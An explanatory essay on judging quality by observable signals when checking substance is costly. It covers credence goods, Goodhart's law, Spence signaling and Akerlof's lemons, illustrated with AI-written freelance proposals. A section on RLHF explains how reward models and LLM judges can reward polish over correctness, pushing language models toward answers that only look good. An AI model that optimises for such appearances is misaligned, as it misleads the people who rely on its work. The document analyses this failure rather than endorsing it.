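# Judging quality by observable signals when substance is costly to check

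## What it means to judge quality by signals

Judging quality by signals means rating a piece of work, or the person who offers it, by features that are easy to see, because what matters is hard to check. Employers do this with applications, teachers with essays, and journal referees with manuscripts. Economists have written about the problem since the early 1970s. AI developers now face a version of it because they train their systems partly on people's judgments of which answer looks better.

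Suppose a client posts a small coding job, such as repairing a web shop's checkout page, on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for freelance work, and has ten minutes to review the applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on that site with budgets of $30 to $250. The average job drew about 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and about 63 after. Each application consists of a bid, which is the worker's asking price, and a written proposal of about 110 words. The client also sees the worker's star rating, reviews, completion rate and country. Almost no applicant has worked for her before, and about one application in five comes from someone who has never won a job on the platform and so has no track record there. Reading every proposal would mean reading some 7,000 words. Based on clicks and rankings, Galdin and Silbert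 estimate that employers considered only about 17 applications per job.

A shop owner hiring someone to fix her checkout page wants it to work now and still work next month. This is the *substance*, the part of quality the evaluator ultimately cares about, and she can't see it on her screen. She can see *signals*, which are any features of a work or its maker that she can observe easily, such as the bid, the stars, the grammar of the proposal, or whether it mentions her actual bug. A signal becomes a *proxy* when she uses it in place of substance to make the decision. If she hires the applicant who wrote most specifically about her shop, specificity is her proxy for skill, while the applicant's country remains a signal she ignored.

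She could instead check the substance, but this has a *verification cost*, which is the time, money or expertise needed to check one item. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job and judge the result. This is sensible for one or two applicants. But the average winning bid in the later period was about $108, so each trial would cost roughly $11, and trials for all 63 applicants would cost about $680, more than six times the price of the job. That total excludes the client's own time, and the trials help only if she can tell good code from bad.

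### When the buyer finds out

How much a buyer has to rely on signals depends on when, if ever, she can learn a good's quality. Economists sort goods on this basis, using a scheme that Phillip Nelson introduced in 1970 and Michael Darby and Edi Karni extended in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the usual examples. Clothes are a *search good*, which the buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying. Wine is an *experience good*, whose quality she learns by drinking it. A *credence good* is one whose quality, or whose necessity, she cannot judge even after she has received it.

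Car repair is the standard case of a credence good. The owner can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a ten-minute adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice that a customer whose mechanic says he has to replace a part should ask him to put the old one in the trunk. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who knows about cars can also see whether it was broken. An owner who doesn't know about cars can confirm only the replacement, so the same repair can be a credence good for her and close to an experience good for a neighbour who does.

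Economists use the term "credence good" somewhat loosely. In one usage, which Dulleck and colleagues follow, the buyer observes how well the good serves her but doesn't know what she needed. In the other, she knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it. For example, tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods tastes like any other tuna. In both cases, she has to judge quality by something other than the substance.

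Nelson's *Advertising as Information* applies the terms "search" and "experience" to qualities, which helps because most works have both kinds. A cover letter, taken as a text, has almost only search qualities, since the employer can read all of it before deciding anything. But the employer cares about the letter only as a signal of the worker's quality, which they learn after months, if at all. A novel is an experience good. The reader finds out whether she likes it by spending ten hours on it, and until then she has the cover, the blurb and the opening pages.

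A legal opinion is clearly a credence good. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists legal advice beside medical advice among the classical examples, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, group lawyers with doctors, mechanics and financial advisors as sellers who know more than their customers. A client who pays for an opinion that a contract clause is enforceable may never learn whether it was, because the clause may never come before a judge. If it does and she loses, the reason may be bad advice or an unusual judge.

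A research report written by a language model is harder to classify. Its reader can see the length and layout at once. She can check that a cited source exists in a minute, but checking that it supports the sentence citing it might take a quarter of an hour, or ten hours for forty citations. She asked for the report because she didn't know the field, so she is badly placed to notice if it missed the most important work on the question. The report is therefore mostly a credence good, though parts of it can be checked. The coding job is similar. The client will notice if the checkout page fails tomorrow, but she won't see a security hole that nobody has used yet.

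### Why people use proxies anyway

Relying on proxies can be reasonable. Schools use test scores, and people who care about their health count steps. Neth criticises the practice in *Against Proxy Optimization*, but he grants the main point in its favour, that a proxy lets people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

A small calculation shows how good the bargain can be. Suppose that skill and the quality of the proposal both vary among the applicants along a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them, and that the client hires the applicant with the best proposal. Her hire will then be better than the average applicant by

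ρ × m

standard deviations of skill, on average, where m is the expected height of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 60 applicants m is about 2.3. A client who picks at random gets an average worker. A client who checks everybody's skill perfectly gets one who is 2.3 standard deviations above average, and pays hundreds of dollars for the knowledge. With a correlation of only 0.3, the client who skims the proposals gets 0.7 standard deviations, a level that about three quarters of the applicants don't reach. In this setup the correlation is simply the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers, and she gets that share for ten minutes of reading.

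### How proxies fail

The whole gain depends on ρ, which the client doesn't know and which may be close to zero. If the true correlation between proposals and skill is 0.05, the applicant with the best of sixty proposals is barely better than a random one, however confident the client feels. With experience goods such as wine, buyers tend to discover that a signal is useless because they notice when the wine is bad. With credence goods they may never discover it, so a client can go on believing for twenty years that well-dressed lawyers give better advice.

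A signal that once correlated with quality can also stop doing so because it becomes easy to produce. Before language models, writing a proposal that dealt with the details of a particular job took some reading and thought. If good applicants found that work easier than poor ones did, clients could use the proposals to tell them apart (economists call this a costly signal). In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile at the click of a button. Clients cannot see who used it. A fine programmer with weak English and a poor programmer may both use the tool without being dishonest, and the client can no longer tell their proposals apart. If good workers then leave the site because clients won't pay them more than poor ones, the pool of applicants gets worse, which economists call adverse selection.

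The remaining problem is that some producers aim at the signal itself. *Goodhart's law* describes this problem and is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. His 1975 version, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that a statistical pattern will usually break down once someone uses it to control what happens. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the law with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay for tails instead. Residents brought in thousands of them. Soon people saw live rats without tails running about the city, and some residents had started to breed rats for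 the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure, all of which can happen to the client. *Regressional* failure occurs in the calculation above, where the winning proposal is 2.3 standard deviations better than average but its author only 0.7, since part of what made the proposal stand out was luck or a gift for writing proposals. *Extremal* failure happens when the relationship between signal and substance changes far from the usual range. A proposal of 150 words probably took more care than one of 30, but that is no reason to prefer one of 3,000. *Causal* failure happens when the signal and the substance have a common source and someone changes only the signal.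 Good programmers mention the details of the bug because they have understood it, but telling a bad programmer to mention them won't make him understand it. *Adversarial* failure, as in Hanoi, happens when people work out what the buyer rewards and supply that.

Aiming at the signal does the most damage when it draws effort away from the substance. Neth uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to work through an example that applies easily to written work. Let x be a report's polish, meaning its fluency, correct language, formatting and confident tone, and let y be the correctness of its content. The report's true value is x + y. Neither can go below zero, and limited time means that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. A writer does best by splitting the effort evenly, with x and y both at about 3.3 and a total of about 6.6. If the buyer sees only x and pays for it, a writer who maximises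 x pushes it to 4.25 and lets y fall to zero, for a total of 4.25. If he had started at 3 and 3, the report loses almost a third of its value while looking better. But if he had started at 2 and 2, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because rewarding the proxy got a lazy writer to do more work, even though all of it went into polish. Whether a proxy does harm therefore depends partly on how good the work would be without it.

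El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, particularly on its tail, meaning how often the measure is wildly rather than slightly wrong. If enormous overstatements are common enough, a search for the very highest score will mostly find them. This result concerns the limit of ever stronger optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that goal and gap are independent, and find that this does not change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both are rare.

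A measure can remain useful after someone rewards it, so the law should not be read as absolute. John and colleagues prefer the term *proxy failure* and stress that the failure is often partial. Rewarding a proxy creates pressure that pulls it away from the goal, but other forces can limit this. An interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) gives competition as one such force, since a firm whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products will not survive. Competition has this effect where customers can tell that the products are unusable, so it offers much less protection for credence goods.

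John and colleagues also argue that proxy failure doesn't require anyone to intend it. If buyers keep choosing the best-looking work, that selection alone makes work that looks good more common, whether or not its makers understand why they succeeded.

### The same problem in training AI

Selection of this sort is part of how developers train language models. A model that has only learned to continue text from a huge collection of writing is not yet much use as an assistant. To improve it, developers have it produce two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. They collect many such comparisons. Because people are slow and expensive, the developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers, adjusting it until its scores predict which answers people chose. In the usual setup, if answer A scores d points higher than answer B, the predicted chance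 that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a one-point lead, and 88% for a two-point lead. Finally, the developers train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

The person comparing the answers is in much the same position as the client with the sixty proposals. She may have a few minutes to choose between two answers to a question about tax law. If she can check which one is right, her choice reflects their substance. If she can't, she may go by length, confident tone and tidy formatting, and nothing in the data distinguishes her choice from an informed one. The reward model then gives higher scores to answers with those features, and training pushes the language model to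 produce them. A freelancer learns what clients like from a few dozen rejections, but a training run can involve a vast number of scored answers, so even a small error in the scores can strongly affect what the model learns.

Some training relies on direct checks rather than human impressions. Developers can run tests on some code and compare some mathematical results with a known answer, so verifying the part that the test covers takes almost no effort. But a program can pass every test and still have a security hole, and there is often no test for a legal opinion or a research report.

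Developers also need fewer human evaluators when they use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. Unlike a reward model, it is often a general-purpose model working from written instructions. It can read sixty proposals in less time than the client needs for one. But its grades may follow the same polish that sways a hurried human rather than the substance, and a wrong grade takes as much work to detect as it did before.

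The broader research effort is called *scalable oversight*, and it covers methods meant to let evaluators supervise AI work they could not reliably check unaided. In one approach, a second model points out possible errors, so the human only has to check a few specific complaints instead of the whole work. In another, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The client could similarly pay another programmer to review the first one's code. This helps if a specific complaint is easier for her to check than the code itself, but otherwise she has to judge both programmers by their signals.

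## Theory: when a signal separates good from poor

Every applicant for the checkout job wants the client to think he is good, so she needs a reason to believe some of them more than others. In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) likened hiring a worker of unknown productivity to buying a lottery ticket. He used "signals" for features that applicants can change, such as education, and "indices" for those they can't, such as age. He argued that a signal can keep distinguishing good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less, counting time and tedium as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, a signal that is worth sending for one applicant is worth sending for all of them.

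### A proposal that only able workers write

Suppose a proposal tailored to the job takes an able programmer $5 worth of effort, because he quickly sees what is wrong with the checkout page, and takes a weak one $20 worth. Suppose also that being taken for able is worth $12 to either of them. Able programmers gain $7 by writing the proposal. Weak ones would lose $8, so they send two generic lines instead. A client who believes that tailored proposals come from able programmers is therefore right.

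If a writing tool cuts the cost to $1 for both able and weak programmers, the weak ones stand to gain $11, so they write tailored proposals too, and the client can no longer use the proposals to tell who is able. After a few bad hires, she will stop treating a tailored proposal as proof of ability. If half of the applicants are able, sending one might then be worth $6 rather than $12. Everybody still writes them, because $6 is more than $1 and an applicant who doesn't send one now looks weak. Spence found the same outcome in his model and concluded that a job can have stable entry requirements that everyone meets and that convey no information.

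Spence's main example has two groups of workers, who produce 1 and 2 units of value. A level y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and Spence assumes it teaches them nothing useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some bar y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay below the bar if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so the bar must be above 1. The more productive workers reach it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so it must be below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. Employers' beliefs about what education means lead workers to behave in ways that confirm those beliefs, which Spence called an equilibrium.

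Nothing in the model pushes the bar towards the low end of that range. A bar of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a bar of 1.1, but it costs each productive worker 0.4 more. If the two groups are equally large, any bar in the range leaves all workers worse off than they would be without signals, when everyone would earn 1.5. With signals, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Spence also showed that men and women with the same abilities and costs could end up facing different bars, say 1.1 and 1.9, because employers who judge each sex by its own record would see both beliefs confirmed.

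For a signal to work, it must cost weak workers more than able ones, and the client must ask for an amount of effort that is affordable for able workers but too expensive for weak ones. If the tool had cut the cost of a proposal to $1 for able programmers and $4 for weak ones, the ratio between the costs would be unchanged, but everyone would write proposals, since $4 is well under $12. The client could then ask for proposals four times as thorough, which would cost $4 and $16, and only able programmers would write them. When the tool cuts both costs to $1, asking for more thorough proposals cannot help her.

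### When the bar rises

Cheaper writing can therefore leave a signal informative and still make able workers worse off. In the original example, a proposal with just over 60% of the work would have been enough, since it costs weak programmers more than $12. Able programmers could write it for about $3. Now suppose an AI tool has a $6 subscription fee and, with it, the work of a full tailored proposal costs weak programmers $4 and able ones $3. For $12, a weak programmer can now do the work of one and a half full proposals (6 + 1.5 × 4), so the client has to ask for slightly more than that. Able programmers still do best to write it by hand, at about $7.50, so they spend two and a half times as much to give the client the same information.

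In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) analyses a signaling market in which AI companies also set their prices and design their tools. He finds that AI assistance can lower welfare even when the signals still reveal everyone's ability, because the extra work needed to stand out can outweigh the effort the tools save.

Signals can also stop revealing ability in his model. Weak applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start using it for less demanding letters than able applicants do. In the example above, each further unit of work costs $4 for a weak applicant with a subscription and $5 for an able applicant writing by hand. A letter slightly better than everyone else's is then no evidence of ability. An able applicant has to write a far better letter to stand out, and if that costs more than recognition is worth, he submits the same letter as the rest.

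In Vaccari's model, applicants can also prove themselves through something AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari assumes that the trial takes less effort for able workers than for others, and that this gap is larger than it is for writing. Able workers can therefore stand out with the least effort by using the trial first and adding written work only if the trial is too short to deter imitators. Applicants can all look alike only if they have used all the trial time the employer offers, because otherwise an able one could stand out by doing a little more.

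*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models early-career workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, an equilibrium still exists in which employers learn everyone's ability. The less able buy part or all of what they submit, which raises the output that more able workers need to stand out. The most able buy nothing and work harder than they did before AI, unless AI is very cheap. As the price of AI approaches zero, effort disappears and standing out no longer benefits anyone. If workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

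This model assumes everyone is equally good at using AI. Cetemen and Ozdenoren contrast it with a 2019 model by Frankel and Kartik, in which people also differ in their skill at manipulating a signal. In that model, as manipulation gets easier, the signal reveals more about this skill and less about the trait the evaluator cares about.

### A model in which AI helps some people more

Differences in how much people gain from AI are the centre of Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. They write the quality of an applicant's pitch as

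s = a + e_n + G·e_g + noise

Here a is effort and e_n is expertise, the substance the evaluator wants to know. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and e_g is the boost AI gives to this applicant's pitch. The noise covers luck and anything else unrelated to expertise. Expertise and boost follow bell curves across applicants, and they may be correlated.

Unlike in Spence's model, all applicants here choose the same amount of effort, because they find effort equally hard and gain equally from a better pitch. The evaluator can work out that amount and subtract its effect. She learns about an applicant's expertise from the pitch because experts write better pitches with the same effort.

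Her best estimate of someone's expertise starts at the average and moves up or down according to how far the pitch is above or below what she expected. She multiplies that surprise by a weight, which equals the covariance of signal and expertise divided by the variance of the signal. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, in their own units. Correlation is the same thing rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.)

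The average squared error of these estimates measures *screening accuracy*, meaning how closely an evaluator's estimate of ability matches the truth. It has a simple formula. The variance of expertise splits into two parts, the variation her estimates capture and the variation they miss. Her estimates vary by the squared weight times the variance of the signal, which works out as ρ² times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between signal and expertise. What they miss is therefore

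average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

The error is zero when the correlation is perfect and rises to the whole variance of expertise when there is no correlation, in which case she might as well assume that everyone is average. Galdin and Silbert fitted a Spence-type model to real applications and estimated that the correlation between signals and ability was 0.55 before language models. By this formula, that correlation leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained.

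In a numerical example, the variance is 1 for expertise, 1 for the noise and 0.5 for the AI boost. Without AI, the signal's covariance with expertise is 1 and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. So ρ² is 1²/2 = 0.50, and the error is 0.50.

With AI, let c be the covariance between expertise and boost. The signal's covariance with expertise becomes 1 + c, its variance becomes 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 2c, and

ρ² = (1 + c)² / (2.5 + 2c)

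The table gives the results for three values of c. The last column uses the ρ × m rule from the checkout example to show how many standard deviations above average the client's hire would be if she took the best of sixty proposals.

| | Covariance of signal and expertise | Variance of signal | ρ² | Average error | Skill of the hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
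| AI, boost unrelated to expertise (c = 0) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| AI helps novices more (c = −0.4) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| AI helps experts more (c = +0.4) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.8 |

AI leaves accuracy unchanged when ρ² stays at 0.50, that is, when (1 + c)² = 1.25 + c. This simplifies to c² + c − 0.25 = 0, and the positive solution is c = (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.21. Someone one standard deviation above average in expertise therefore has to gain about 0.21 more from AI than the average applicant does. A slight advantage for experts isn't enough, because part of the boost is unrelated to expertise and adds noise that the advantage has to offset.

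The equation also has a negative solution, about −1.21, but with these variances the covariance can't go below −0.71. Below −1.21, AI would help novices so much that they wrote better pitches than experts, and an evaluator who knew this could do well by preferring the worst pitches. That would require the boost to vary more than four times as much as expertise does, and Cowgill and colleagues also think it unlikely in practice.

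The evaluator's error depends on how the boost from AI varies across writers. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the evaluator would subtract that amount and the error would stay at 0.50. In the proposal example, a tool that treated everyone alike ruined the signal because the client learned only from who bothered to write, and once the tool was available everybody did. Here the evaluator reads the text, and an expert's is still better than a novice's. If the tool instead replaced everyone's text with something equally good, it would help novices more, by exactly the amount of expertise they lacked. The pitches would then differ only by noise, and the error would rise to 1. So the effect of a writing tool depends a good deal on whether people use it to edit text based on what they know or to substitute for that knowledge.

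The similarity of pitches is an unreliable guide to how much AI has damaged them as a signal. In this example, AI makes pitches more alike only if c is below −0.25. When c is between −0.25 and 0.21, pitches vary more than before, but the evaluator still learns less from them.

The error also varies with expertise. Suppose a programmer's expertise is 2 standard deviations above average. Without AI, the evaluator on average places him 1.0 above. With AI, she places him 0.8 above if the boost is unrelated to expertise, and only 0.4 above if AI helps novices more (c = −0.4). Her error for a programmer of average expertise falls from 0.25 to 0.24 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, because her estimates now stay closer to the average for everyone. In the model, pay is proportional to her estimate, so the best workers lose the most pay, which gives them a reason to leave.

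### Whom the help reaches

Cheap AI writing tools can therefore destroy information or add it, and their price doesn't determine which. A tool will lower c if it supplies an expert's terms and concerns to people who lack them, and raise c if its output depends on how well the user can instruct and correct it.

Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the second kind with an informal test by the science communicator Cleo Abram. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. Both did better with DALL·E, but the artist, who could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history, received much higher ratings. Because the test compared only one artist and one novice, it shows only that such a case is possible. In their own experiments, Cowgill and colleagues estimated a slightly negative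 covariance overall and a positive one among people from non-English-speaking countries.

AI might also add information by reducing the noise in a person's pitch, which Cowgill and colleagues assume it does not change. Some of the noise in a programmer's proposal may come from bad English, which is a poor guide to the quality of his code. If a tool removed half of the noise variance and did nothing else, ρ² would rise to 2/3 and the error would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. For a client hiring across borders, this could matter as much as the covariance does.

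### What the evaluator has to know

The exact cutoffs depend on the assumption that expertise, boost and noise follow bell curves. Cowgill and colleagues also simulated a version in which each takes only two values, using about 128,000 randomly drawn distributions. A higher covariance typically went with a smaller error when AI was available, but the covariance no longer determined the error by itself. They also assume that the employer wants expertise and has no use for skill with AI. A client who wants the page fixed and doesn't mind how may value that skill too, and then part of the boost is substance rather than distortion.

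A more demanding assumption is that evaluators know AI is available and how its benefits are distributed, but not how much it helped any one applicant. On a real platform, some applicants use AI and others don't, and the client can't see which. Cowgill and colleagues model this by letting the hidden amount of AI use, rather than the boost, vary between applicants. The formulas keep the same shape, but the relevant covariance is now between expertise and use. The signal loses information if weak applicants use AI more, and gains some if experts use it sufficiently more than others.

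Suppose a tool adds the same 1.4 units to every pitch written with it, and half of the applicants use it, regardless of their expertise. If the client could see who used it, she would subtract 1.4 from their pitches and her error would be 0.50, as it was without AI. If she can't, the hidden use adds about 0.5 to the variance of the signal, and her error rises to about 0.60. This loss comes entirely from not knowing who used the tool, so reliable disclosure would remove it. Disclosure would help less if the boost varied from person to person, because the client would know who used AI but not how much each of them gained.

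In another extension, Cowgill and colleagues let applicants choose how heavily to use AI, with those who care more about the reward using it more. What the evaluator can infer then depends on whether the applicants who care most are also the experts.

The model does not cover evaluators who are unaware that applicants use AI, but the same numbers can be used to estimate how much unawareness adds to their error. Suppose AI raises the average pitch by 1, and the client still reads pitches as she did before, with a weight of 0.5 on any surprise. She will overrate the average applicant by 0.5. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, her error is 0.88, compared with 0.60 for a client who knows about AI. If AI helps experts more (c = +0.4), her error is 0.68, which is worse than before AI, although a better informed client would do better than before. If it helps novices more (c = −0.4), her error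 is 1.08, which is worse than the error of 1 she would get by ignoring the pitches and assuming that everyone is average.

Her mistake does less harm if she only wants to pick the best of sixty applicants who all have the tool, since overrating them all equally doesn't change their order. It still matters when she decides how much to offer, or whether any of them is worth hiring.

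## Theory: how unchecked quality drives good producers out

Adverse selection can begin when buyers can't tell good work from poor. Akerlof (1970) explained the process in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Owners learn from driving a car whether it is good or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers can't see the difference, so both kinds sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. The owner of a good car would get less than it is worth, and so tends to keep it. The average car on offer then gets worse, and buyers lower their price again.

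### A flood of poor reports

The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a good research report is worth $100 to a client and costs $70 to write, while a poor one is worth $40 and costs $10. If clients could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, since each is worth $30 more than it costs. If they can't, the most a client will pay for any report is the average value,

40 + 60λ

where λ is the share of good reports among those on offer. Good writers cover their costs only if this comes to at least $70, so they stay only if λ is at least one half.

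At λ = 0.6, clients pay up to $76. A good writer makes a profit of $6 per report and a poor one makes $66. Suppose the market has 60 good reports and 40 poor ones, and an AI tool then lets the poor writers produce 90. The share of good reports falls to 60 out of 150, or 0.4, and the price falls to $64. Good writers would lose $6 on every report, so they stop. Clients soon realise that only poor reports are left, and pay $40. An extra 21 poor reports would have been enough to drive out the good writers.

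A client can't solve this by paying more. At $70 the good writers would come back, but the poor ones would stay, and she would pay $70 for reports worth $64 on average.

After the collapse, nobody is cheating her, because she pays $40 for reports worth $40. The loss comes from the 60 good reports that are no longer sold, which would have been worth $1,800 more than they cost. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money buyers lose to cheats.

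The good writers in this example all leave at once because they have the same costs. If their costs differed, those with the highest would leave first, the price would fall, and the next group might follow. Akerlof gives an extreme case in which nothing sells. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At any price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three quarters of p, so they won't pay p for it. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. The market for reports survives in a reduced form only because poor reports are worth more than they cost.

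The model requires that sellers know the quality and buyers cannot find out. Akerlof chose cars as his example because they were easy to understand, and his evidence from real markets is suggestive at best. For example, he cites a 1956 survey in which 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65 did. Adverse selection could explain this, since people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy. But so could retirement, because people lose their employer's group insurance when they stop working.

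Whether AI sets off such a collapse depends on how much it cuts the costs of good and poor producers. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume that AI can replace human labour in making poor content but only assist it in making good content. In their model, cheaper AI therefore cuts the cost of poor content by a larger proportion, which increases the amount of poor content and leaves society worse off. A different assumption can change the outcome. If the tool also cut the cost of a good report from $70 to $60, good writers would stay in the market as long as λ was at least one third, so they would stay even in the flood described above.

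### What a check is worth

Suppose the client can now find out whether a report is good before she buys it, at some verification cost, and that the price is $70. She gains $30 from buying a good report and turns down a poor one, so each report she checks brings her $30λ on average, before the cost of checking. She therefore has less incentive to check when a larger share of reports is poor. At λ = 0.4, checking pays if it costs less than $12 per report. At λ = 0.1, it pays only below $3, because she has to check ten reports on average to find a good one, instead of two and a half.

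When more than half of the reports are good, she already gains something by buying at $70 without checking. A check then adds only 30(1 − λ), or $12 at λ = 0.6. It adds the most, $15, when half of the reports are good. It adds little when nearly all of them are good, because she rarely finds one to reject, or when nearly all are poor, because she rarely finds one to buy.

These figures assume that the check never errs and that the buyer keeps the whole $30. She can keep it if she is the only buyer who checks, because no one else will offer good writers more. If other buyers also checked and competed for the good reports, they would bid the price up towards $100, and each would gain less from checking.

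A check's errors matter most when good work is rare. The last column of the table gives the value of a check that approves one poor report in five, a false positive rate of 20%.

| Share of good reports (λ) | Highest price without checking | Value of a perfect check at a price of $70 | Value of a check that approves one poor report in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $76 | $12 | $9.60 |
| 0.5 | $70 | $15 | $12 |
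| 0.4 | $64 | $12 | $8.40 |
| 0.1 | $46 | $3 | Nothing |

At λ = 0.1, the imperfect check isn't worth using even if it is free. Out of 100 reports, all 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 poor ones pass, so a client who buys the reports that pass gets mostly poor ones.

A reader's own gain from checking content may also understate what the check is worth to everyone. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a reader who checks makes it easier for other readers to recognise quality, but they don't pay her for this. Readers therefore check less than would be best for them as a group.

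### Good producers who stop trying

In the example, each writer's quality is fixed, and the average falls because the good ones leave. A good writer could also stay and write poor reports. At a price of $76, he earns $6 for a careful report and would earn $66 for a careless one. A client who sees only that quality is falling can't tell whether good writers have left or stopped trying. The difference matters because finding better applicants won't help if the way she pays them gives them a reason to be careless.

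Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this second problem. They begin with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters argued that teachers would work harder, while opponents argued that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what the tests measure. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

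In one of their models, a homeowner hires a contractor. She can measure some things, such as whether he finishes on time, but not others, such as attention to detail. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain amount, say eight hours a day, and doesn't care how he divides the time. On a flat fee, he will divide it as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, he will spend all his time on speed, because attention to detail earns him nothing extra. If the job is worthless to her without any attention to detail, her best contract is a flat fee, even if she can measure speed well.

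This result depends on the two tasks competing for his time. If working on one makes the other easier, the best bonus in the model is larger. A programmer who has to understand the code to finish quickly may understand it better if his client pays him for speed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that their theory can explain why a publication might pay freelance writers by the word and its own reporters a fixed wage. An independent contractor owns the assets that careless work would damage, so a strong incentive to produce more is less dangerous. A freelance writer's main asset is presumably his reputation. They also show that an employer does best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. For example, a client could pay one programmer for each feature he completes and another a flat fee to look for security holes.

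### Cheaper writing with the same amount of checking

Three theoretical papers from 2026 apply ideas like these to AI. Each paper's main result comes from assuming that AI makes work much easier to produce but not as much easier to check.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a research field in which readers know each author's reputation, meaning the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Suppose that using a correct paper gains her $30 and using a wrong one costs her $30, the same stakes as for the client who buys reports at $70. If a check costs $6, she ignores authors whose papers are right less than 20% of the time, trusts those whose papers are right at least 80% of the time, and checks the rest. If a check costs $12, she checks only authors whose papers are right between 40% and 60% of the time,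 and at $15 she checks nobody.

In this model, what readers give up to check a paper can increase even if the check takes no more work, because they could have spent the time checking other papers. When papers become easier to write, authors write more of them, but readers have a fixed amount of attention and check only as many as before, so the share they check falls towards zero. Eventually, readers decide whether to use a paper only by who wrote it. They ignore papers by unknown authors and use those by established authors without checking them.

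Kuhle uses no data. He derives his result by holding attention fixed while writing gets easier. He also assumes that reputations are fixed and accurate, which may be too optimistic. An established author whom nobody checks could become careless and still keep his reputation.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) adds costly inspection to Akerlof's model. The good producers have spent years learning their field, while the others rely mainly on AI. When checking quality costs buyers more than it gains them, they pay every producer a price based on average quality. Good producers leave if that price is below their costs. The model assumes that good work is worth more than it costs to make, and that poor work is worth enough to cover its own costs but less than the cost of making good work. The reports above fit these conditions.

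This result depends on the assumption that inspection no longer pays. Under Cao's simple rule, inspection pays when the difference in value between good and poor work, multiplied by the reliability of the check, exceeds the cost of checking. The rule would justify spending up to $60 on a perfect check of a report. But at λ = 0.4 the client gains only $12 from checking, because most of the reports she checks are poor and she buys none of those. The rule can greatly overstate the value of checking because it leaves out the share of good work, which the fuller version in the paper's appendix includes.

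Cao supports the theory with examples from four fields. Doctors still review AI-drafted medical notes. Lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish them for fabricated citations. Journal referees can't keep up with the volume of papers, and online platforms reward whatever attracts attention, regardless of how it was made. These examples fit the theory but don't test it, because Cao doesn't estimate the costs or benefits of checking in any of them.

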